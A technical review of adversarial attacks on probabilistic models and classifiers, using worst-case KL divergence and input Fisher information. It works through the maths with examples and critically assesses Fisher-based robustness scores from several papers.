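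4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Clamp any entries of x + δ that are out of range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then estimate the KL divergence for the final δ with a larger set of new samples.

Gloeckler and colleagues took 200 steps with five samples each and used 256 samples for the final estimate. For Gaussian models, they computed the divergence in closed form. Five samples per step can be enough because the errors in the gradient partly cancel over 200 steps. For 10,000 test inputs, the search still evaluates the perturbed density and its gradient 10 million times for each tolerance.

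The random start is necessary because the gradient is zero at δ = 0. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) explains that the KL divergence is smallest at this point, so its first derivative must be zero. For a model that returns N(x, 1), the divergence is δ²/2 and the gradient is δ, so a search that starts at zero never moves, while one that starts at 0.01 moves steadily outwards. With a sampled KL, the estimated gradient at zero is usually nonzero, but it is pure noise.

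Many attacks on classifiers do not have this problem because they maximize the loss on the correct label, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean input. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along the sign of that gradient. The same step on the KL divergence would leave the input unchanged, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at δ = 0.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) runs an attack on the KL divergence throughout training, so the attack must take little compute. It uses power iteration, which the 2015 paper describes. Power iteration starts with a random direction, computes the gradient a tiny distance along it, uses the gradient's direction as the next one, and repeats. Each round favours the directions in which the output is most sensitive. The perturbation is the final direction scaled to length ε. This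 takes much less compute than 200 steps, but it uses only the model's behaviour very close to the clean input, so it can miss a worse perturbation further away.

### How to tell whether the search was too weak

The worst-case KL is at least as large as the divergence caused by any perturbation within the tolerance. A search therefore gives only a lower bound, apart from sampling error, and a low score can mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed a more damaging perturbation.

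Gradient ascent can miss the worst perturbation. Suppose a model returns N(x², 1), the clean input is 1, and the perturbation δ can be at most 0.5 in either direction. Increasing x to 1.5 moves the mean to 2.25 and gives a divergence of 0.78 nats, while decreasing x to 0.5 moves the mean to 0.25 and gives 0.28 nats. Gradient ascent from a small negative δ ends at −0.5, with a divergence of 0.28 nats, because reaching +0.5 would require going back through δ = 0, where the divergence is zero. Half of all random starts fail this way, but the chance that five independent starts all fail is 3%.

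Classifiers have a similar asymmetry. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that in two-class logistic regression, a small step against the predicted class causes a larger KL divergence than an equal step in its favour. The difference is of third order in the step length, so a second-order approximation omits it. If the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the step changes the log-odds by 1, the divergence is 0.059 nats for a step against that class and 0.035 for a step in its favour. Trying −δ as well as δ takes only one more evaluation.

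Restarts also introduce a small upward bias. If 20 searches all find perturbations with a true divergence of 0.125 nats, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the largest estimate will be about 0.18 on average. Choosing the best perturbation with one set of samples and estimating its divergence with another avoids this bias.

Another check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same magnitude, as Gloeckler and colleagues did. If only one direction in a 200-reading recording affects the output, a small random perturbation has on average 1/200 of the effect of the best one. If the attack barely beats noise, either the attack has failed or the model is about equally sensitive in every direction. The score should also never fall as the tolerance grows, since every perturbation allowed at a smaller tolerance is still allowed at a larger one. If it does fall, starting the search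 at the larger tolerance from the perturbation found at the smaller one fixes the problem.

For a very small tolerance ε, the worst-case KL divergence should be close to ½λε², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information, the matrix that gives the KL divergence to second order. Gloeckler and colleagues show that this formula holds at every tolerance for the exact posterior of a linear simulator with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, so they could compare their attacks on trained networks with the true worst case for that posterior. With enough training simulations, most of the divergences they found were close to this worst case. Attacks on mixtures of Gaussians and neural spline flows, a flexible kind of normalizing flow, found smaller divergences. They say that either the attack was too weak or these models were too smooth. More samples and restarts would help distinguish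 the two explanations.

This matters when comparing different types of model. Gloeckler and colleagues note that simple Gaussian models may appear more vulnerable only because the attacker can compute their KL divergence exactly. A flexible model whose divergence must be estimated by sampling might score better just because it is harder to attack.

### Attacks on Bayesian predictive models

The models that Arce and colleagues attack add another difficulty, because their predictive density is itself an average over the model parameters γ:

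π(y|x) = E[π(y|x, γ)]

The gradient of ln π(y|x) is the ratio of two averages, E[∇π(y|x, γ)] / E[π(y|x, γ)]. Estimating both averages from a finite number of parameter samples generally gives a biased estimate of the ratio, because the average of a reciprocal differs from the reciprocal of an average.

Suppose two parameter values are equally plausible and give densities of 0.1 and 0.9. The true average is 0.5, and its reciprocal is 2. With one sample, the estimated reciprocal is either 10 or 1.11, which averages 5.56. With two samples the expected reciprocal is 3.78, and with four it is 2.63. More samples per estimate reduce the bias but never eliminate it, and averaging many estimates does not reduce it.

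Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo. The exact answer equals the crudest estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each for doubling the number of samples. In the example, the series starts 5.56 − 1.78 − 1.14 and converges to 2. At each step, the algorithm picks one term at random, estimates only that term, and divides it by the probability of picking it, so the expected result equals the sum of the series. To reduce the noise in a correction, the algorithm compares the estimate from all the samples with the average of the estimates from each half.

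The later terms need more samples, so the algorithm picks them less often. If the probability of each term is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), where ℓ is the number of doublings, the expected amount of computation is finite for any τ above 1. At τ = 1.5, it is about 2.2 times the amount needed for the crudest estimate. Arce and colleagues chose τ by trial to balance computation against noise. On a linear model with a known gradient, their estimates had no visible bias.

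Arce and colleagues' attack minimizes the KL divergence from the attacker's target to the model's prediction, so, unlike with the worst-case KL, a smaller value means a more successful attack. Their experiments on real data used linear regressions to predict wine quality, the heating needs of buildings, and Californian house prices. The target was a Gaussian with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. They also reported how far the attacked prediction had moved from the clean one.

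| Data set | To target, no attack | To target, ε = 0.2 | To target, ε = 0.5 | From clean, ε = 0.2 | From clean, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 | 1.30 | 7.55 |
| Energy | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 | 0.47 | 2.98 |
| Housing | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 2.85 | 11.35 |

For wine, the divergence to the target falls from 20.02 to 8.41, while the divergence from the clean prediction rises from 0 to 7.55. Only the divergence from the clean prediction resembles the worst-case KL, and it is probably an underestimate because the attack was not designed to maximize it.

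The housing results suggest that the search is imperfect. A larger tolerance can't increase the smallest achievable distance to the target, yet the distance the attack reached rises from 0.82 to 0.89 at a tolerance of 0.5. The rise is within the reported uncertainty, but the prediction also moved about four times as far from the clean one in KL divergence without getting any closer to the target.

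The same algorithm can estimate the worst-case KL with a few changes. The clean prediction replaces the attacker's target, and the search maximizes the divergence instead of minimizing it. The search also needs a random start because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean input. Arce and colleagues could start there because their objective's gradient is usually nonzero at that point.

Some predictions are hard to attack because their uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which changing x does not affect. In a simulated regression with only ten training points, Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the predictive variance without moving the mean. For a point close to the training data, even a tolerance of 1, equal to the standard deviation of each input, was not enough. The attack had to move the input farther from the data, so that uncertainty about the model's parameters added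 more to the predictive variance. With 1,000 training points and independent inputs, there was little parameter uncertainty to exploit, but attacks could succeed again when the two inputs had a correlation of 0.98.

More flexible models were also vulnerable. For one wine, a perturbation of length 0.7 raised the probability that a Bayesian neural network assigned to a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

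Arce and colleagues also attacked a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities, which is 0 when the network is certain and ln 10, about 2.3 nats, when all ten digits are equally likely. Without an attack, entropy was low for digits and higher for notMNIST, a collection of images of letters, so a user could set aside high-entropy images as unfamiliar. The attacks pushed the predictions for digits towards equal probabilities and those for letters towards certainty. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, but at a tolerance of 0.5 the difference in entropy between the two collections had almost disappeared. When they kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy was much lower after the attack than before it.

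## Fisher information as the limit for very small perturbations

Attacks have to search because the KL divergence can depend on the perturbation δ in complicated ways. But if the model is smooth and δ is very small, the divergence is approximately a quadratic function of δ, determined by the input Fisher information matrix I(x). This matrix gives the most damaging small perturbation, the size of its effect, and the average effect of random noise.

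### Deriving the quadratic formula

Let x be a clean input with d entries, and let s(θ) and H(θ) be the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of ln q(θ|x) with respect to x. E denotes the average over θ drawn from the clean estimate q(θ|x).

1. Expand the log density at the perturbed input to second order:

   ln q(θ|x + δ) ≈ ln q(θ|x) + δᵀs(θ) + ½ δᵀH(θ)δ

2. The forward KL is the average of ln q(θ|x) − ln q(θ|x + δ). Substituting the expansion cancels ln q(θ|x) and leaves

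   D ≈ −δᵀE[s(θ)] − ½ δᵀE[H(θ)]δ

3. The first-order term vanishes. The gradient of a logarithm is s = ∇q/q, so

   E[s] = ∫ q (∇q/q) dθ = ∇ ∫ q dθ = ∇1 = 0

   The density integrates to one for every x, so any increase at some values of θ comes with an equal decrease at others.

4. Differentiating s once more gives H = ∇²q/q − ssᵀ. The average of ∇²q/q is the second derivative of ∫ q dθ, which is again zero. Therefore E[H] = −E[ssᵀ].

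5. Substituting this into step 2 gives

   D(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀI(x)δ, with I(x) = E[s(θ)s(θ)ᵀ]

For a model that returns N(x, 1), the gradient is s = θ − x. Its average square is 1, so I(x) = 1 and the formula gives δ²/2, as before.

I(x) contains only first derivatives of the network, even though it describes the curvature of the KL divergence. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes* that the network's second derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero at the clean input. A model that returns N(x², 1) and one that returns N(2x − 1, 1) therefore both have an input Fisher information of 4 at x = 1, because their means have the same slope there.

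### An example in which the formula is exact

Suppose θ has the prior N(0, 1) and we measure it once, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior N(0.990x, 1/101), which has a standard deviation of 0.0995. The gradient of its log density with respect to x is 100 times the difference between θ and the posterior mean, so

I(x) = 100² × 1/101 = 99.0

A change of 0.1 in x gives ½ × 99.0 × 0.1² = 0.495 nats. The Gaussian formula for the KL divergence gives the same answer, since the mean moves by 0.099, almost one posterior standard deviation.

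The two formulas agree for perturbations of any size because the log density is a quadratic function of x, so the expansion in step 1 has no further terms. For example, a change of 1 gives 49.5 nats under both formulas.

Gloeckler and colleagues used this linear case to check their attacks. If x = Aθ + b plus Gaussian noise with covariance Λ, and the posterior has covariance Σ, then I(x) = Λ⁻¹AΣAᵀΛ⁻¹ for any number of parameters and readings. This formula describes the exact posterior, so the sensitivity in the example is not a defect of any network. Networks that they trained on too few simulations tended to be more sensitive than the exact posterior.

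### Smoothness conditions

The derivation assumes that the log density is twice differentiable in x, that the set of possible θ does not change with x, and that we can differentiate inside the integral in steps 3 and 4. The last condition holds for a classifier with smooth probabilities, because the integral is then a finite sum.

An estimate that is uniform between x and x + 1 violates the second condition. Its log density is constant wherever it is defined, so the gradient is zero and the formula gives a divergence of zero, although the true divergence is infinite for any shift.

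In *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) derive the formula for the reverse KL and get the same matrix. To use it for many inputs at once, they also assume that a single constant bounds the third derivatives of the density at every x. Without this assumption, how small a perturbation must be for the formula to be accurate could differ greatly between inputs.

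Isolated corners do less harm, as long as we compute I(x) from gradients. For example, the density ½ exp(−|θ − x|) has a corner at θ = x. A shift of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.0048 nats, close to the 0.005 that the formula predicts with I(x) = 1. But the second derivative of the log density is zero everywhere except at the corner, so computing −E[H] instead would give zero. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on training methods, distinguishes these two versions of the Fisher information and points out that the gradient version needs only first derivatives.

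### Three matrices called Fisher information

The usual Fisher information in statistics is computed from the likelihood p(x|θ) by differentiating with respect to θ and averaging over the data. A large value is desirable because the data then determine θ precisely, whereas a large I(x) means that the estimate is sensitive to changes in the data.

The Fisher information about θ and I(x) can be almost equal or very different. In the example above, they are 1/0.1² = 100 and 99.0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead, they fall to 0.01 and 0.0001. With data this noisy, the posterior stays close to the prior, so tampering with x has little effect.

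The third matrix describes the effect of small changes to the network's weights when the data stay fixed. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) derives it by applying the same expansion to the weights and averaging the KL divergence over inputs. The KFAC tutorial uses this matrix to choose better training steps. For a network with a single weight w that returns N(wx, 1), the Fisher information is w² with respect to the input and x² with respect to the weight. At w = 2 and x = 0.1, these are 4 and 0.01.

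Papers often write F for all three, so it is worth checking which variable the gradient refers to.

### The most damaging direction and a random one

I(x) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Any perturbation is a combination δ = c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d, and the formula becomes

D ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d²)

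The squares c₁², …, c_d² add up to the squared length of δ, which can be at most ε². The attacker does best by spending all of it on the largest eigenvalue, λmax. The worst small perturbation is therefore ε times the top eigenvector, and

K(x, ε) ≈ ½ε²λmax

A random perturbation of length ε spreads its squared length evenly over the d directions on average, so each c² averages ε²/d. The average divergence is

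½ε² × trace(I(x)) / d

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The worst perturbation is therefore dλmax/trace times as damaging as the average random one. This ratio is 1 if the estimate is equally sensitive in every direction and d if it is sensitive in only one.

The linear example shows the difference if the same θ is measured 200 times. The posterior mean depends only on the average reading, so the only direction that matters is the one that shifts all readings equally. Its eigenvalue is almost exactly 100. A perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction moves each reading by only 0.007, less than a tenth of the noise, but gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. A random perturbation of the same length gives 0.0025 nats on average. A slight constant offset in the instrument would therefore do far more damage here than a little extra random noise.

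Random noise would have to be about 14 times as long (√200) to do as much damage on average. Similarly, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be longer than the worst perturbation by a factor of order √d to change a linear classifier's label. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, its theorem implies that noise 17 times as long as the worst perturbation changes the label at most 1% of the time. According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018), later work extended the √d scaling to more general classifiers.

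Trying many random perturbations hardly helps find the worst case. If a model with 3,072 inputs is sensitive in only one direction, the most damaging of 1,000 random perturbations typically produces about 0.4% of the worst-case KL.

The quadratic formula does not explain the whole gap that Gloeckler and colleagues measured. On five of their six simulators, the divergence was several orders of magnitude larger under attack than under random noise. To second order, this ratio cannot exceed d, which is 50 for the epidemic simulator and 200 for the neuron simulator. A thousandfold gap on either would have to come partly from the network's behaviour outside the range where the formula holds.

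Two papers confuse the trace with the largest eigenvalue. Pensia and colleagues state in a lemma that the divergence equals ½ε² times the trace in every direction, but their proof shows only that this is an upper bound. With the 200 readings, the lemma would overstate the average effect of random noise by a factor of 200. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry, Zhang and colleagues incorrectly give the average divergence as ½σ² times the largest eigenvalue instead of ½σ² times the trace. The two are equal only if all the other eigenvalues are zero.

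The eigenvector result also depends on the Euclidean norm. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the top eigenvector under a Euclidean limit, but then changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the eigenvector's entry. This is the best choice under the max norm if I(x) has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Otherwise it can fall well short. If I(x) is diagonal with entries 1.1, 1 and 1, the step changes only the first input and gives a divergence of 0.55ε² nats, while changing all three inputs by ε gives 1.55ε².

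### Formulas for Gaussian outputs and classifiers

Suppose the model returns a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. Let J be the Jacobian of the mean, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of μ with respect to each entry of x. Then

I(x) = JᵀΣ⁻¹J

The formula measures how much the mean moves relative to the width of the estimate. If a model's standard deviation halves and its mean responds to x as before, I(x) quadruples. An overconfident model therefore looks fragile even if its best guess is no more sensitive than a well-calibrated model's.

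The standard deviation can also depend on the input. With a single input and a single parameter,

I(x) = (μ′² + 2σ′²) / σ²

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to x. Gloeckler and colleagues give the version for several parameters with separate standard deviations.

Researchers used the fixed-covariance formula to study vision before it became common in work on attacks. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise to the outputs of image-processing models. They then computed each model's eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues to predict which distortions of a photograph people would notice most and least. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) recounts that the models fitted a database of human quality ratings equally well, but their eigenvectors were quite different,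 and people judged the resulting distortions to differ greatly in severity.

For a classifier, let f₁, …, f_K be the scores that the last layer, the softmax, turns into probabilities p₁, …, p_K. The gradient of the log probability of class k is the gradient of its own score minus the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities:

∇ ln pₖ = ∇fₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives

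I(x) = JᵀBJ, with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where J is now the Jacobian of the scores. B has the entries pₖ(1 − pₖ) on its diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere.

With two classes, the Fisher information matrix reduces to p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of the log-odds. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.9 and a change of 1 in the log-odds, the quadratic approximation gives ½ × 0.09 = 0.045 nats. The exact values are 0.059 when the log-odds decrease and 0.035 when they increase.

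Zhang and colleagues use B to bound λmax, the largest eigenvalue of I(x). In the appendix, they prove that λmax is at most 2 max pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the square of J's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The main text omits the factor of 2, which makes the bound false. For example, for two equally probable classes whose scores are the inputs themselves, λmax is 0.5, but the bound in the main text is 0.25.

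The matrix B also explains why random noise has so little effect on classifiers. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at most K − 1 eigenvalues of I(x) are nonzero. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. At most nine directions in that space affect the output to second order, so the worst small perturbation is at least 341 times as damaging as the average random one.

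The softmax formula also applies to language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu and colleagues use it to find which earlier tokens most affect a prediction, by considering small changes to the vectors that represent those tokens. When a Llama model translated Dante's *Inferno*, the method sometimes traced an output word to one Italian word and sometimes to a whole phrase.

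### Earlier attacks and detectors

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the top eigenvector to attack image classifiers. Their method finds it without building the d × d matrix I(x). To multiply I(x) by a vector v, the method takes the dot product of each class gradient with v, multiplies the gradient by that number, and averages the results over the classes. Repeating this multiplication, a form of power iteration, leads to the top eigenvector.

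On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the full eigendecomposition was intractable, while power iteration took 48 seconds. Using a random sample of about a fifth of the classes cut the time to 3 seconds without making the attack noticeably less effective.

The quadratic formula gives the same value for v and −v, so Zhao and colleagues choose the sign that raises the loss on the correct label. The algorithm printed in Wei and colleagues' paper omits this check and may therefore make the classifier more confident in the correct label.

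Zhao and colleagues also trained a second classifier to recognize attacked images from the eigenvalues of I(x). *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) also detects attacks, but uses the Fisher information about the network's weights. Martin and Elster treat a large value as a sign that an image does not fit what the network has learned. Even a small network has around a million weights, so they compute the trace, or the effect of one chosen change in the weights, instead of the whole matrix.

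They tested this on MNIST, where their attack lowered a network's accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. In pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image had the higher score 92 to 94% of the time, even though some of the attacks had failed to change the label. The result supports using the Fisher information about the weights as a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how far a perturbation can move the output.

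### When the formula fails

For a perturbation of finite size, the KL divergence differs from the quadratic formula by a remainder whose leading term usually grows with the cube of the perturbation size. The table compares the divergence with the formula in simple cases.

| Model | Clean input | Change | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean x², standard deviation 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
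| Same | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation x | 1 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Same | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian with mean max(0, x), standard deviation 1 | −0.01 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Two classes with log-odds x | 6.9 | −10 | 0.05 | 3.1 |

The formula ½ε²λmax can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case KL divergence, so it is not a bound. For the first model, its error shrinks to about 5% when the perturbation has size 0.05.

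The fifth row has a corner like those in networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). The output is flat to the left of the corner, so I(x) is zero there, but a small step to the right reaches the sloping part.

The last row is more worrying for classifiers. Log-odds of 6.9 correspond to a probability of 0.999, so p(1 − p) is only 0.001. Zhang and colleagues call regions of such high confidence stable and robust, which is true for tiny perturbations. A larger perturbation can still flip the label, and the formula then underestimates the divergence by a factor of about 60.

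Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the remainder R. If no third derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the entries of δ exceeds M in absolute value, then

|R| ≤ (M/6) d^(3/2) ||δ||³ for the Euclidean norm

|R| ≤ (M/6) d³ ||δ||³ for the max norm

These bounds are too loose to be useful for images. With 3,072 pixel values and a max-norm tolerance of 8/255, the second bound is about 149,000 × M, so it guarantees an error below 0.001 nats only if M is below seven billionths. The powers of d appear because the bounds cover the case where every third derivative is as large as possible and all of them add up. Along any single direction, the ordinary Taylor bound is ε³/6 times the largest third derivative along that line, with no factor of d.

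They then measured the error on 500 CIFAR-10 images for four classifiers. For ResNet18, the error was 0.00068 nats at a tolerance of 8/255. They divided this by the largest eigenvalue of I(x), 0.77, and got 0.00088. Across all their models and data sets, this ratio ranged from 0.00004 to 0.0033, and they concluded that the error is small enough to ignore.

However, the error should be compared with ½δᵀI(x)δ, the term it corrects, rather than with the largest eigenvalue. This relative error depends on the direction of δ, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. If every pixel changes by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74. For a perturbation of that length along the top eigenvector, the quadratic term would be 1.16 nats and the error only 0.06% of it. With a random sign for each pixel, the quadratic term would average between 0.0004 and 0.0034 nats, depending on how many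 of the nine possible directions contribute, and the same error would be between 20% and 180% of it. The measurements therefore do not show whether the approximation is excellent or useless.

All four classifiers had also gone through adversarial training, which usually makes a model's output smoother. Errors for ordinary networks could be larger.

One can check the formula by comparing ½ε²λmax with the true KL divergence at x + εv and x − εv, where v is the top eigenvector. Even if the values agree, another direction may give a larger divergence at that tolerance, so v works better as a starting point for gradient ascent than as a replacement for it.

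## Scoring a model by its Fisher information without an attack

Zhang and colleagues propose scoring a classifier without attacking it, so that a weak search cannot distort the result. Their score uses λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information I(x). Zhao and colleagues had already used λmax to describe how vulnerable a classifier is at a single image. To compare whole models, Zhang and colleagues average over a test set in two ways:

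- R_norm is the average of λmax. A lower value should mean a more robust model.
- R_spec is the average of 1/λmax. A higher value should mean a more robust model.

R_norm and R_spec can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has a λmax of 1 on one image and 0.001 on another, while model B has 0.1 on both. Model B is more robust by R_norm (0.1 against 0.5), but model A is more robust by R_spec (500.5 against 10) because its eigenvalue of 0.001 dominates the average of reciprocals.

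### Computing the largest eigenvalue

Zhang and colleagues enlarge their images to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so an input has 150,528 entries and I(x) has about 22.7 billion. Nobody needs to build this matrix, because it is a sum of only K terms, one for each class:

I(x) = Σₖ pₖgₖgₖᵀ, where gₖ = ∇ ln pₖ

Let G be the matrix whose K columns are √pₖ gₖ. Then the Fisher information matrix is I(x) = GGᵀ, so its rank is at most K. The much smaller K × K matrix P = GᵀG, with entries √(pⱼpₖ) gⱼ·gₖ, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, P is 10 × 10.

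For example, suppose two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the gradient w of the log-odds has length 1. The gradients of the two log-probabilities are 0.1w and −0.9w, so P has 0.009 and 0.081 on its diagonal and −0.027 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0.09 and 0. The first equals p(1 − p), which agrees with the softmax formula.

With few classes, a full eigendecomposition of P is fastest. In a timing test with 10 classes, the eigendecomposition took 0.0016 seconds and power iteration took 0.014 seconds. With 10,000 classes, the eigendecomposition took 30 seconds and power iteration took 1.4 seconds.

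A third method, random probing, draws a random vector z with K entries, computes zᵀPz/||z||², and keeps the largest value over many draws. No draw can exceed λmax, so the result is always too low. On randomly generated matrices, the largest value from 1,000 draws fell short of λmax by 14% with 10 classes and by 74% with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet. Probing I(x) directly with random vectors in a 10,000-dimensional input space gave a result more than 99% below λmax with 10 classes.

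That last result matters for users who can query a model but have no access to its gradients. For them, Zhang and colleagues use finite differences. They pick a random direction u of length one, evaluate the model at x + hu and x − hu with a small h such as 0.001, and estimate

gₖ·u ≈ [ln pₖ(x + hu) − ln pₖ(x − hu)] / 2h

The sum of the squares of these values, weighted by pₖ, is uᵀI(x)u. The directions have to come from the full input space because building P requires the gradients.

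The scores computed without gradients are far too low. For a ResNet18 classifier of chest X-rays, R_norm was 5.95 with gradients and 0.0056 without. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 0.73 with gradients and 0.0032 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the higher dimension and call it an order of magnitude, but the scores differ by factors of about 1,060 and 230, so no single correction would fix both.

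They nevertheless call the two versions consistent, because the X-rays have the higher R_norm under both. With only two data sets, the versions would rank them the same way half the time by chance. The version without gradients comes closer to measuring sensitivity to random noise than sensitivity in the worst case. Changing one input value at a time would recover the gradients, but it would take 301,056 queries per image.

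### How the scores compare with attacks

Zhang and colleagues planned to use 500 test images per data set and two attacks of 20 steps each. One attack, PGD, is projected gradient ascent on the loss of the correct label, with a max-norm tolerance of 8/255. The other, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), uses the class scores before the softmax and balances success against the size of the perturbation. The success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images whose predicted label the attack changes.

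The clearest support for the score comes from comparing one architecture before and after training on CW attacks. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this training lowered R_norm from 2.38 to 0.82, a drop of 66%, and CW's success rate from 94% to 30%, a drop of 68%. PGD's success rate fell by only 13%.

The next table compares four architectures on CIFAR-10, all after training on CW attacks.

| Model | R_norm | R_spec | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) |
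|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

VGG16 is the most robust model in every column. R_spec ranks the models in the same order as CW, while R_norm swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. PGD succeeds most often on ViT-B-16, which neither score predicts. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the models had been trained against a different attack. But a score that does not depend on the attack should be most useful for attacks the models were not trained against.

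The success rates are also less precise than they look. Each of the eight matches a whole number of images out of 77, 74, 66 or 84 (17/74 is 22.97%, for example), which suggests that they come from about 100 test images instead of 500. PGD would then have succeeded on 73 of 77 images for DenseNet121 and 64 of 66 for ViT-B-16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

R_spec also varies a lot between samples. In the 500-image comparison before and after CW training, ResNet18 had an R_spec of 186.46 instead of 124.61, while its R_norm was 0.82 instead of 0.77.

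The paper also ranks the architectures in theory, by multiplying upper bounds on how much each layer can stretch its input. DenseNet121 should be the least robust by this measure, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, but VGG16 came first in the experiment. An upper bound can be far above the true value, so a ranking by bounds may not match the models' actual robustness.

Comparisons across data sets are harder still. These are the results for ResNet18:

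| Data set | R_norm | R_spec | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.95 | 36.28 | 37.08 | 98.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.69 | 62.07 | 94.83 |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.44 | 95.24 | 100.0 |

The ImageNet model is about five times less sensitive than the X-ray model as measured by R_norm, but the CW attack changes its label on 95% of images, compared with 37% for the X-ray model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet results to the variety of images in the dataset, and they list dependence on the data as one of the score's limitations.

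R_spec again gives the same order as CW, probably because the images with the smallest λmax dominate R_spec. The model is usually most confident on these images, so an attack that works on class scores has to change the scores the most there. R_spec may therefore mostly measure confidence.

### Why a confident classifier can get a good score

Zhang and colleagues' claim that highly confident regions are stable holds only for small perturbations. A classifier with one input x, two classes and log-odds ax shows how this affects the score. Its decision boundary is at x = 0 for every positive slope a, and its input Fisher information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. The table gives the Fisher information at x = 1 and the KL divergence when an attacker moves the input from x = 1 to x = −1.

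| Slope a | Probability of the predicted class | I(x) | 1/I(x) | KL by the quadratic formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 220 | 0.009 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000008 | 1.2 million | 0.000002 | 20.0 |

The three classifiers assign the same label to every input, and an input is the same distance from the boundary in all three. By the reciprocal score, the classifier with slope 10 is 43 times as robust as the one with slope 1, but crossing the boundary changes its output about 22 times as much.

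The classifier with slope 10 has the lower KL divergence if the attacker can move the input by less than about 0.7, but the higher one if the attacker can move it further. The score measures sensitivity only very close to the clean input, where a confident classifier's probability curve is almost flat.

This flattening is called saturation. At x = 1, p(1 − p) is approximately e^(−a) when a is large, so it shrinks exponentially as the slope grows, while a² grows only quadratically. Zhang and colleagues derive the general version in their appendix. If g is the gap between the highest class score and the next, then for a confident classifier

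λmax ≈ e^(−g) ||∇g||²

A large gap therefore makes λmax small even if the gap itself changes steeply with the input.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEVER, an older score that also requires no attack, as the gap divided by an estimate of its steepest gradient near the input. This estimates a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. For all three classifiers in the table, the score is exactly 1, the true distance to the boundary. The CLEVER values that Zhang and colleagues report for comparison contain only the gradient.

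### Does saturation explain VGG16's score?

VGG16 has an average λmax of 0.09. If λmax were the same on every image, R_spec would be 11 instead of 97,685.6, so λmax must vary enormously between images. A single image with a λmax of 0.0000001 among 100 could account for the whole score.

Saturation easily produces such values. Zhang and colleagues report an average gradient norm of 0.07 for VGG16. With a gradient of that size, the approximation above gives a λmax of 0.0000001 when the model's confidence is about 0.99998. If the model were undecided between two classes, the gradient would have to be about a hundred times smaller than the average to give the same λmax.

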